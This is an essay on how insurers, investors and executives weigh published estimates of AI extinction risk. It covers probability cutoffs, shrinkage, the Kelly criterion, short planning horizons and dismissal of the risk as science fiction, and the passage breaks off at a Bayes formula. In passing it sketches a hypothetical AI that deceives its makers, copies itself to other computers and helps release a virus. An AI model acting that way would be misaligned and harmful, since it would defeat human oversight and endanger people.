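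Most warnings about AI differ from the mugger's offer, however. The mugger can raise the reward without limit, but extinction could kill only the roughly eight billion people alive today. Warnings that also count future generations are more like the mugger's offer. Kosonen cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of 10²⁴ expected future lives, which makes reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point worth 10¹⁶ lives. Professional risk-takers can refuse to act on that calculation, but even on the superforecasters' estimate, the expected deaths among people alive today are enormous.

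In some industries people work hard to prevent accidents far less likely than Buffon's 1 in 10,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the rate of jet engine failure at about 1 in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash at well under 1 in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots in simulators to land on the remaining engine, and pilots plan for a failure before every take-off. The essay suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to probabilities above 1 in a million. A passenger might ignore a 1 in a million chance of a crash, but airlines make millions of flights a year, so that rate would produce several crashes annually.

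### Dividing a danger into pieces

Whether a danger falls below a cutoff can depend on how someone describes it. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that an analyst divides this into 100 equally likely, mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. If the analyst ignores everything at or below Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, they will cross out all 100 scenarios and report no danger. If they had divided the same danger into 50 broader scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 5,000, they would have reported the full 1%.

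Time can be divided in the same way. Kosonen points out that extinction by asteroid is extremely unlikely in any given hour. Buffon's own example has this weakness, since a man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is a good reason to write a will. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 in 35,000 a day if the danger is constant. Someone who considered only each day's risk from AI could follow Buffon's rule for ten years and never take the danger into account.

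In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected to cutoffs on similar grounds, arguing that people who ignore a tiny risk at every choice can end up accepting a large total risk. Smith and Monton replied that people should judge relevantly similar choices together. By the same reasoning, the analyst should have added up the probabilities of every way AI could cause extinction and compared the 1% total with the cutoff.

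Deciding in general which outcomes to group together is harder. One proposal is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad. Kosonen notes that this could divide even a very high chance of extinction into negligible probabilities, because extinction on different dates would count as different outcomes. Extinction on February 16, for example, is slightly better than extinction on February 15 because everyone gets an extra day.

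Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small slice of probability at each end. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the analyst would drop the single worst of the 100 scenarios and keep the other 99, which have a combined probability of 0.99%. Dividing the scenarios more finely would not change that total. The EU's capital rule for insurers treats the worst outcomes in much the same way, but its cutoff is 0.5%, 50 times Buffon's.

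Tail discounting also has awkward results. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who uses it never prefers a chance just below the cutoff of helping 10⁸⁰ people to a chance just above it of helping one person. Dangers that develop in stages cause trouble for any cutoff. Suppose researchers have a 1 in 100 chance of making a certain breakthrough, which would give AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The overall chance is 1 in 100,000, so someone who follows Buffon refuses to pay for cheap precautions now. If the breakthrough comes, the same person faces a 1 in 1,000 danger and may pay heavily for protection. Kosonen shows that such reversals can lead people who use cutoffs to pay for things they could have kept for free, and that judging similar choices together does not solve the problem.

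Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a cutoff will either lead people to ignore risks they should not, including a person's certain death, or be too demanding for ordinary people to apply. Managers use a cutoff to save attention, but they save very little if they must first identify and add up every route to an AI catastrophe.

A cutoff is more persuasive when someone applies it to the chance that their own action will make a difference. A fund manager who sells shares in an AI company has almost no chance of preventing an extinction, even if extinction is 10% likely. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of three arguments that cutoffs undermine the case for protecting the far future. Kosonen responds by imagining an asteroid heading for Earth and many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of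 hitting it. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, the asteroid strikes, though together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Large investors could likewise influence AI companies more together than any one of them could alone.

### Shrinking weak estimates

A risk-taker can reject cutoffs and still doubt published estimates of AI extinction risk. Forecasters have no track record on extinctions, and their estimates differ widely. Statisticians combine an unreliable estimate with a prior, which is what they would have believed without the estimate. The less reliable the estimate is compared with the prior, the closer their answer stays to the prior, an effect called shrinkage.

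For small probabilities, it is convenient to work in powers of ten, so that 1 in 1,000 becomes −3. If both the prior and the estimate have errors that follow a bell curve on this scale, then:

new guess = prior + *w* × (estimate − prior), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

Here *s* is the typical error in the prior and *t* is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose a skeptic notes that our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 30,000 decades, and chooses a prior of 1 in 100,000 (−5) for extinction in any decade. Hubinger's estimate is 10% (−1). If the skeptic thinks both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, *s* and *t* are both 2 and *w* is one half. The new guess is −5 + ½ × 4 = −3, or 1 in 1,000, which is a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate.

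But 1 in 1,000 is only the midpoint of a wide range, and multiplying a probability by a loss requires the average. If the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 1 in 100,000, the average is about 5%, although the midpoint in powers of ten is again 1 in 1,000. In the skeptic's case, the average is about 2.6% after removing impossible values above 100%. That is about a quarter of Hubinger's estimate, but it is still a substantial probability of extinction.

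If skeptics are much more confident in the prior, and believe that 1 in 100,000 is right to within a factor of about three (*s* = 0.5), the average falls to about 1 in 31,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff. Weak evidence therefore justifies ignoring the danger only for people who have good reason to trust a very low prior. Our species' long survival is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but poor evidence about a technology that did not exist for nearly all of that time. Disagreement among experts is no reason to trust a low prior either. Shrinkage can also raise an estimate, so someone whose prior was 5% should adjust the superforecasters' 0.38% upward.

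One reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* commented that people should take tiny probabilities seriously when they rest on good evidence, as those for asteroids do, and distrust ones that are more or less made up. The writer replied that it might be reasonable to cut AI estimates by orders of magnitude if the whole idea seems outlandish, but that people should then take the reduced number at face value. Someone who cuts an estimate because the evidence is weak, and then ignores the result for the same reason, counts the same doubt twice.

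### The gambler's rule against ruin

Professional gamblers have a rule that gives small chances of disaster more weight: never risk everything. The mathematics behind it is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Suppose a gambler has a probability *p* of winning each bet and stakes a fraction *f* of their money at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Because the results multiply, the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

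*g* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

Growth is fastest when *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of their money each time, and it will grow by about 2% per bet in the long run.

Staking everything gives a better expected value, since the expected sum grows by 20% per bet. After ten bets the average result is about six times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. The formula rules out staking everything because at *f* = 1 it contains the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. No gain can make up for that, however small the chance of losing. A gambler who treated human extinction as losing everything would therefore refuse even the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, whatever benefits AI might bring.

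The obvious objection is that everyone accepts some risk of death. Francis observes in *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, that a car might kill you on the way to the shops, but staying at home to avoid it would be unreasonably timid. Staying at home also carries some risk of death, so if death counts as minus infinity, every option scores the same and the Kelly criterion cannot help anyone choose. Gamblers avoid the problem by applying the criterion only to their betting money.

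Extinction differs from one person's death in ways that partly answer the objection. If each of eight billion people separately had a 1 in 20,500 chance of dying this year, about 390,000 would die, and the survivors would raise the victims' children and carry on their work. A 1 in 20,500 chance of everyone dying together has the same expected number of deaths, but if it happened, nobody would be left to recover. In addition, people who cross the road choose that risk for their own benefit, whereas the people who build AI would impose the risk of extinction on everyone else.

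These differences are good reasons to give extinction more weight than its expected deaths alone would warrant. They do not justify an infinite penalty, because every option humanity has carries some risk of extinction. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could also cause it, and advanced AI might make either of them more or less likely. With a large but finite penalty, the probability of extinction and the size of the benefits both matter.

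The Kelly criterion is more useful to a fund manager when the catastrophe is survivable. A manager who limits the fund's stake in AI companies can keep a crash in their shares from ruining the fund. No stake size protects the fund from human extinction, and the people who decide how much of that risk to take are mostly in AI companies and governments.

### Which AI estimates the arguments cover

The published estimates of extinction risk are above all of the cutoffs when the cutoffs are applied to the total risk over the whole forecast period. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's cutoff, and the 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe that the skeptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussions is 12 times the cutoff. Kosonen also cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which they call very conservative, of at least a 1 in 1,000 chance over the next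 century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. The superforecasters' estimate falls below Buffon's cutoff when converted to annual odds, but only because the period is shorter. Under Buffon's cutoff, people could still reasonably ignore the risk if their own estimate for the whole century is below 1 in 10,000.

The argument from weak evidence applies to low estimates as well as high ones. It can justify a much lower figure than Hubinger's, but a negligible figure requires a confident prior that the historical record does not support.

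The argument about making a difference does not depend on the estimate, so it can excuse one fund manager from spending clients' money on preventing extinction even if Hubinger is right. It is much weaker for governments, or for groups of investors large enough to influence the AI companies.

The gambler's rule is a reason to take even the superforecasters' estimate seriously, although nobody can follow it literally when the loss is human life. The rule applies in its ordinary form to a survivable catastrophe that would bankrupt an insurer or a fund, and the relevant probability is then the chance of a loss that large from any cause.

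## Short planning horizons

A planning horizon is the period over which a decision-maker counts consequences, and an AI catastrophe may well happen after it ends. Some people with short horizons give distant losses less weight. Others ignore whatever happens after they leave the job, or assume they will see trouble coming and get out in time.

### How far ahead each profession looks

Insurers usually sell property and liability cover for one year at a time and then set a new price. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway is a huge insurer, cited this practice in response to a shareholder proposal for a report on the dangers of climate change to the insurance business. He said such worries might be justified if Berkshire wrote 10- or 20-year policies at fixed prices (Carrier Management, 2016). Life insurers look much further ahead because some of their policies last for decades.

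Fund managers commonly report to their clients every quarter. No contract fixes how long they hold a listed share, but clients may leave after a year or two of poor results. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, traditionally run for about ten years, and their managers try to sell the stakes before the fund closes.

Large companies generally pay their executives an annual bonus and a longer-term award. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report*, which covers the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500, describes the bonus as a way to align pay with short-term goals. For the longer-term award, 96% of the 200 companies in Meridian's *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* measured performance over only three years.

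Chief executives usually stay longer than that. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index* puts the average tenure of those who left large listed companies in 2025 at 7.1 years, down from 8.3 in 2021. A 2026 update of the same title, by O'Kelley and Combe, gives an average of 9.0 years for the 101 who left in the first half of that year. Even so, a chief executive halfway through a seven-year tenure has only three or four years left.

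### Shrinking distant losses

Time discounting converts a future loss into an equivalent loss today. If *r* is the annual discount rate and the loss is *t* years away, then:

weight = 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss 20 years away counts for about 15% of its size. This is because a firm that invests $15 million now at 10% would have about $100 million in 20 years, which could pay for a $100 million loss.

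Discounting shrinks the AI estimates less than people might expect. If all of Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction fell in the tenth year, it would get a weight of 39%, making it equivalent to a 3.9% chance of extinction today. If the chance were spread evenly over the decade, the average weight would be 61%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is spread over 78 years, so it shrinks much more, to the equivalent of about 1 in 2,000, but that is still roughly five times Buffon's cutoff.

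A 10% discount rate is also hard to justify for a catastrophe. Investors demand returns that high from shares partly as payment for bearing risk, and a loss that comes when everything else is failing should be discounted at a lower rate. At 3%, a loss 20 years away keeps 55% of its weight. The reasoning about setting money aside does not apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate. A 10% rate applied to lives would mean that a death in 20 years matters about a seventh as much as a death today, which few people would defend.

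### Leaving before the loss arrives

Someone who expects to leave their job in three years may count losses in full until then and ignore any that come later. Time discounting is much less extreme, because it still gives a loss in the fourth year some weight. Guttentag and Herring described this problem in banks, where the gap between a manager's exposure and the bank's grows when shocks are rarer, managers change jobs more often, or pay is more short-term.

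Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed others for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, and found evidence that executives sacrifice the future for the present. About 78% said they would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that meant losing a small amount of value.

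One question described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%, so it was worth doing. If the project would leave earnings exactly where analysts expected them, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it would leave earnings ten cents a share short, the average fell to 59%, and the proportion who were certain to go ahead fell from 45% to 18%. Technology companies were especially reluctant, at 51% on average.

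Executives who will turn down a profitable project to avoid a ten-cent shortfall are unlikely to spend much on preventing a disaster that may never happen. Spending on safer AI systems looks much like the research and maintenance they said they would cut. But the survey is more than 20 years old, only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the sacrifices in it were small. It shows how executives behave near the end of a quarter, but gives little evidence of how they would treat a threat to the company's existence.

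It also suggests that pay plans are a poor guide to planning horizons. Executives said they cared about earnings targets mainly because of the share price, their reputations and their careers, and much less because of bonuses. Many thought meeting the targets was the lesser evil, since investors punish companies harshly for small shortfalls. If they are right, a longer bonus period would change little unless investors also became more patient.

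### Expecting to get out in time

A lender who can call in a loan next month may see no point in studying what could happen next year. Before the debt crisis of 1982, international banks limited their exposure to foreign countries mainly by making short loans, which they expected to stop renewing if conditions worsened. Guttentag and Herring called this a policy of revocable commitments. They quote Citibank's 1981 annual report, in which the bank told shareholders that shorter maturities reduce the risk because they "permit adjustments in exposure" as conditions change.

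The belief that a position can be reversed in time removes the reason to look for warning signs. A bank that could reverse its position quickly and cheaply would gain little from estimating the odds of a default several years away or building reserves against one, because it would need only to notice trouble slightly before everyone else.

Guttentag and Herring explain why this rarely works. One bank can get its money back if another takes over the loan, but all the banks can't get out at once, because a heavily indebted country can seldom repay much of its debt at short notice. If well-informed banks try to leave, the others notice and refuse to lend, and the country stops paying everyone, so short-term loans become long-term ones whatever the contract says. In December 1982, four months after the crisis began, the nine largest American international banks had claims on Mexico worth an average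 of 45% of their capital.

Investors in AI companies have the same problem when they plan to sell before a crash. Each needs a buyer who is less worried, and a warning clear enough to prompt one investor to sell will prompt others. Sometimes there is no warning. In the CrowdStrike outage, Malek's example of a realistic AI disaster, shareholders learned about the faulty update when customers' computers crashed. Selling shares also wouldn't protect an investor from human extinction.

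### The tragedy of the horizon

The best-known argument about short horizons in finance concerns climate change. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made it in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a 2015 speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London. He argued that the worst effects of climate change will come after the periods that businesses, politicians and central banks consider, so the present generation has no direct incentive to prevent them. Central banks look about two years ahead when they set interest rates, and about a decade for financial stability.

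Carney thought that by the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, it "may already be too late". The damage depends on the total carbon emitted, so early action costs less. He later said in *A New Horizon* (2019) that the horizons of banks, investors and financial policymakers are too short.

AI fits this argument only in part. Safety research and regulation plausibly take years, so companies and governments would have to begin before the danger is obvious. But Hubinger's forecast of extinction covers the next decade, which is within Carney's horizon for financial stability. If that forecast is right, a central banker could not cite a short planning horizon as a reason to leave AI to others.

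Respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th out of 33 risks over two years but fifth over ten. The Forum suggests that the two-year ranking may be low because respondents think the harms are still fairly distant, or because they count them under more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. If the first explanation is right, an insurer with one-year policies and an executive with a three-year award would both have a reason to focus on other risks.

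The same respondents made AI the eighth most common choice for the top risk of 2026, though it ranked 30th over two years. Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose it, but a small group of very worried people can lift a risk into the top ten when everyone picks just one. The two-year and ten-year rankings instead used everyone's estimates of how severe each risk would be.

The jump to fifth place shows that people who give AI little attention in the short term can consider it one of the world's most serious risks when asked about a longer period. It does not show that they think a catastrophe is likely within ten years, because those estimates covered likely impact, not probability, and many respondents may have had job losses or fraud in mind.

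### Warnings of catastrophe within a decade

If short horizons were the main reason for neglecting AI catastrophe, warnings that it could happen soon should have reduced the neglect. The warnings of September 2026 provide a rough test. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hubinger and Coxon spoke out days after OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had described AI as entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said the warning was reverberating on Wall Street and might complicate Anthropic's share sale.

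Investors heard about the danger, but none of the four people Axios interviewed gave timing as a reason for staying calm. This counts against short planning horizons as an explanation, though four interviews are little evidence.

The test is also harder to interpret than it seems, because a decade is longer than most professional planning horizons. The share of Hubinger's 10% that falls within a given horizon depends on how the risk is spread over the decade. The table compares a constant risk with one that doubles every year.

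| Horizon | Who has it | Chance of extinction if the danger is constant | Chance if the danger doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Insurer with annual policies | 1.05% | 0.01% |
| 3 years | Executive with a standard long-term award | 3.1% | 0.07% |
| 7 years | Chief executive with an average tenure | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| 10 years | Venture capital fund | 10% | 10% |

If the danger is constant from year to year, a short horizon is a weak excuse for discounting it, even for an insurer. But if the danger doubles every year, which is closer to Hubinger's view, an executive with a three-year award could believe Hubinger completely and still see only a 1 in 1,400 chance of catastrophe before the award pays out. In that case, only people who look seven or more years ahead had a strong reason to react in September.

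Shareholders should be among those people, even if they plan to sell next year, because the price they get will depend on the later profits the next buyer expects. If a company's profits grow by 5% a year forever and its discount rate is 10%, about 63% of its value comes from profits more than ten years away. Investors who discuss a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic must be counting on profits in the distant future. If they count the gains from that future but leave out the losses, something other than a short horizon must explain the omission.

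Their calm may not mean they ignored the risk, however. Suppose investors treated Hubinger's 10% as the chance that this company would become worthless during the decade, with the danger constant over those ten years and zero afterwards. The company would lose about 8% of its value. Swings of that size are common in the shares of young technology companies, and the warnings also gave investors a reason to expect more spending on AI. The market could therefore have looked much as Axios described even if investors took Hubinger seriously.

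Short horizons remain a good explanation for why insurers and executives close to leaving discount AI catastrophe, but they explain much less about investors in fast-growing AI companies. If forecasts of catastrophe within two or three years became common and professional risk-takers were no more concerned, short horizons would explain very little about any of these groups.

### When a short horizon is sensible

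An insurer that sets a new price every year needs to be roughly right about only the coming 12 months, and can stop selling cover whenever the risk becomes too high. Suppose a survivable AI disaster had the odds in the last column of the table, and an insurer sold €100 million of cover against it. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the fair price would be about €10,000 in the first year, €660,000 in the seventh and €5.1 million in the tenth.

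Buffett used this argument to separate the concerns of a citizen from those of a shareholder. In IR Magazine's *Yearly letter from major investor holds important lessons for IROs*, he accepts that climate change might keep a citizen awake at night, but says someone "thinking only as a shareholder of a major insurer" should not worry about it. Malek, too, was speaking only as an investor, and neither denied the danger.

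Long forecasts are also unreliable. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Report* (2025) describes companies redesigning executive pay partly because it is hard to set financial goals several years ahead. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of payouts widened from 65 points in 2020 to 100 points in 2025. If boards struggle to predict their own company's profits over three years, they have good reason to distrust predictions about AI in 2036. Waiting for better information can be wiser than paying now to protect against the wrong disaster.

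But waiting works only if the information arrives before the loss, and AI has already improved faster than superforecasters expected. In the example above, an insurer whose estimate was always a year out of date would charge half the fair price. Even specialists with access to a developer's evidence can be unsure whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, as METR was about an Anthropic model.

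An annual policy can also bind an insurer for decades, because many liability policies cover harm done during the policy year even if the victim claims much later. Carney said that asbestos was expected to cost insurers $85 billion in the United States, although most people had once thought the risk small. If AI systems are causing harm that nobody has noticed yet, insurers may already be liable under expired policies.

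The insurer's investments are exposed too. Carney warned that underwriters who sensibly withdraw cover from risky properties can reduce the value of buildings their own firm owns. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover AI failures while holding shares and bonds in AI companies. Withdrawing cover also leaves society exposed to the risk. Carney described parts of the Caribbean where storms had made private insurance unobtainable. There, mortgage lending dried up and people abandoned whole neighborhoods.

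The speed of an AI catastrophe is a more serious problem. The insurers in Carney's speech could adjust because climate losses grow over many years and each bad year helps them estimate the next. A cyberattack by an AI system that shut down several countries' power grids could cause most of its losses within days. Insurers could raise their prices at the next renewal, but they would first have to pay claims under existing policies.

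Even a gradual danger can produce a sudden loss if many investors change their minds together. Carney feared that a rapid reassessment of climate risk could destabilize markets and bring on the crisis investors had hoped to avoid. A warning that persuaded investors of AI's dangers could likewise destabilize the shares of AI companies, and those who had planned to sell in time would all be trying to sell at once.

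Repricing cannot help with an irreversible catastrophe, whether it comes quickly or slowly. An insurer that undercharges for storms can recover its losses from later premiums, and an investor who misjudges one company can learn from the mistake. Neither is possible after extinction, so protection against it has to come beforehand, from people willing to act on forecasts they know are unreliable.

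## Scenarios dismissed as science fiction

People who call AI catastrophe science fiction usually dismiss the scenario because it resembles a film, without asking whether each step could happen. An investor who ignores a small or distant danger has at least formed some idea of how likely it is or when it might happen.

### The label in use

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, is the most prominent user of the "science fiction" label. Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* reports that in January 2026 he complained on a podcast that respected people had spread a "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world. In a July interview with Axios (2026), he said Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence policy and called the end of humanity "complete nonsense". After the September warnings by Coxon and Hubinger, he put the chance of an AI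 doomsday at 0%, according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). The skeptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together to discuss the question gave a higher figure, 0.12%.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has three steps. Companies build systems more capable than people, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people fail to notice or stop them before they do something lethal. Many AI experts reject one of these steps. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Either claim would defeat the argument if true, but calling the argument science fiction does not address any of its steps. Huang may have better reasons than he gives in interviews. He also has a financial interest in the question. Axios' *Nvidia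 CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he can sell more chips if AI grows quickly and governments restrict it less.

Other executives reject the warnings for different reasons. *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears* (Mullick, 2026) describes Andrew Feldman, whose company also makes AI chips, stressing AI's potential benefits. This does not answer the warnings either, because a technology can have enormous benefits and still be dangerous.

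Stephen Messer, co-founder of the AI company Collective[i], criticized the people giving the warnings. In his October 2026 Fortune article *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) argued that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." He said pessimists predicted mass unemployment from about 2013 to 2023, then moved on to superintelligence and extinction when the jobs did not disappear. He offered data for the first part of this account. By his figures, American unemployment was still only 4.5% in August 2026, and he cited a study in which Anthropic's own economists found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI.

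These figures are good evidence that AI has not already caused mass unemployment. They have almost no bearing on extinction, which Hubinger expects from systems that nobody has built yet. Messer's charge about motives also applies to him, because he runs an AI company. If everyone in the debate has a commercial interest, it makes sense to check each step of the argument independently.

Messer and Huang do have historical grounds for distrusting dramatic claims about AI. Grba (2025) notes in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days, partly because the theory is vague and partly out of opportunism. An investor who remembers several disappointments has reason to expect another.

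Those disappointments also affected the researchers. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote in April 2023 that his colleagues had been too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction. In *Facing AI extinction*, he traces this to the years before 2012, when several waves of hype had come to nothing. Most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and turned to narrower tasks such as driving. Krueger had assumed that they had good reasons for not worrying about extinction. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical, and that many of his colleagues did not know the arguments. Investors who assume that AI experts are calm because they have examined the danger may be making the same mistake.

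### Why the danger does not feel real

People who reach for the label often have no real example of the danger to recall, and the availability heuristic leads people to underestimate risks when examples don't come easily to mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone, describes a subtler effect in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, though most of the experiments he reviews there have nothing to do with AI. A 1962 study of people who lived on flood plains found that the floods they had recently experienced seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. The CrowdStrike outage could similarly limit what an investor such as Malek can easily imagine, since it is the worst software failure he can easily remember.

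People's memories of dangerous AI come from films. Yudkowsky noticed that reporters seldom treat the *Terminator* films as prophecy but do discuss them as if the events had already happened once. He calls this the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence. Knowing that a story is false may not protect people from its influence. In one experiment, researchers mentioned either 1215 or 1992 before asking subjects when Einstein first visited the United States. These absurd dates shifted the guesses as much as plausible ones did. A film could therefore make one person too worried about AI and another too scornful, and both would be using it in place of evidence.

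Joe Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, thinks the main problem is that people don't feel the risk. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that gives the world cheap energy but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off. Hubinger gave AI the same odds over a much shorter period without provoking a similar reaction. Nuclear power brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI feels like something that makes everyday life a little easier. Wiggins concludes that bland probabilities will change few minds, and that attitudes may shift only after a bad experience, such as a long power cut caused by AI.

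Wiggins offers no data on AI, but experiments on other topics support him. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a risk by how good or bad the thing feels. In a study Yudkowsky describes, people who read about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power then judged its risks to be lower, even though they had read nothing about its risks. Financial analysts judging unfamiliar shares expected the ones they liked to have both high returns and low risk, although higher returns normally come with higher risk. An investor excited about AI companies could easily underestimate the risks of AI in the same way.

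Feelings also respond weakly to the size of a loss. Researchers who raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold found that people would pay only about four times as much to remove it. If investors react the same way, they may be only a little more concerned about a catastrophe that kills billions of people than about an outage that costs billions of dollars.

Some people may take the danger seriously in private and keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Krueger recalls that when a reporter asked at a White House briefing whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone, the press secretary could not suppress her laughter. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where people were completing a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those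 who sat with two actors who ignored it. The subjects could see that the actors were calm but could not know why.

An analyst who raises extinction in a meeting risks being laughed at and gains nothing if the warning is right. If the analyst stays quiet and a disaster comes, all the other analysts will have missed it too. This could explain why the subject does not come up in the meetings that Naveen Sarma described, but the evidence is indirect, because people would also be silent if they weren't worried.

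### The cost of added detail

Distrusting a vivid story can also be reasonable, because each added detail is one more thing that has to be true, which makes the story less probable. Yet most people intuitively judge a more detailed story to be more likely. Yudkowsky describes a 1982 experiment in which two groups of professional analysts estimated the chance of an event in the following year. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break, and gave significantly higher probabilities.

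People make the same mistake when they decide how much to pay for insurance. Business students at Wharton who were about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways and $7.44 for the whole trip. They offered the most for the narrowest policy, presumably because a bomb on one particular plane is easier to picture.

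When professionals hear a story in which an AI deceives its makers, copies itself to other computers, persuades a laboratory to make a virus and releases it, they should therefore multiply the probabilities of the steps. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 6%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related argument, according to a forum discussion of *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. He looks at the conventions that writers use to keep their plots coherent and asks whether real AI research follows them. This is much more useful than just calling a scenario science fiction, because it identifies the parts of the story that exist for dramatic effect.

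But rejecting one story removes only that story's share of the danger, because extinction could come about in several ways. Yudkowsky reports that people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is only 48%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. He also observes that a list of alternatives makes for an awkward and unpoetic prophecy, which helps explain why people who warn about AI tell single stories and so invite comparison with films.

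Detailed reassurance has the same weakness. Someone who says AI is safe because developers will test it, regulators will inspect it and engineers can always switch it off may be relying on all three being true. If so, they should also multiply the probabilities.

### Warnings that sounded like fiction

The label "science fiction" could still be useful evidence if warnings that resemble fiction nearly always turn out to be false. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". H. G. Wells had already described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard had read the novel, and after seeing a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech he worked out how a chain reaction might release the energy. Twelve years after the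 speech, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. Wells foresaw the weapon but got many details wrong. In the novel, the bombs explode for weeks and airmen throw them out of planes by hand.

The use of airliners as weapons also appeared in fiction first. Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot crashing a jumbo jet into the US Capitol. In 1995 a captured militant told police in the Philippines about an idea to fly a plane into CIA headquarters. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 reported that Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, credited Clancy's novels more than intelligence reports for his awareness of the danger. Yudkowsky warns against treating the failure to act as simple negligence, because the agencies would have had to pick out the right warnings, without hindsight, from a thousand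 others that looked just as serious.

Other warnings have come to nothing so far. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves until they had consumed all living things, a scenario that became known as gray goo. Nobody has built such a machine in the 40 years since. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, critics went to court to stop it because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It has run for years without harm. Physicists had checked the critics' reasoning and pointed out that cosmic rays with even more energy have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. There is no similar natural evidence to offer reassurance about AI.

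The two hits and two misses can't be read as a 50% hit rate, because these four cases are famous and people tend to remember warnings that came true and forget the rest. A fair count would need a list of all the scenarios that experts had dismissed as science fiction by some past date, drawn up without knowing which ones later happened. It would also need a rule for warnings with no deadline, such as Drexler's. Some warnings that did not come true may still have been sound, since a danger with a 10% chance fails to occur nine times out of ten, and some may have prompted the precautions that prevented the harm. The list could also never include a correct warning of human extinction, because no one would be left to compile it.

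Although the hit rate is unknown, it is possible to work out how strong the label would have to be as evidence. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of true warnings that sound like fiction ÷ share of false warnings that sound like fiction)

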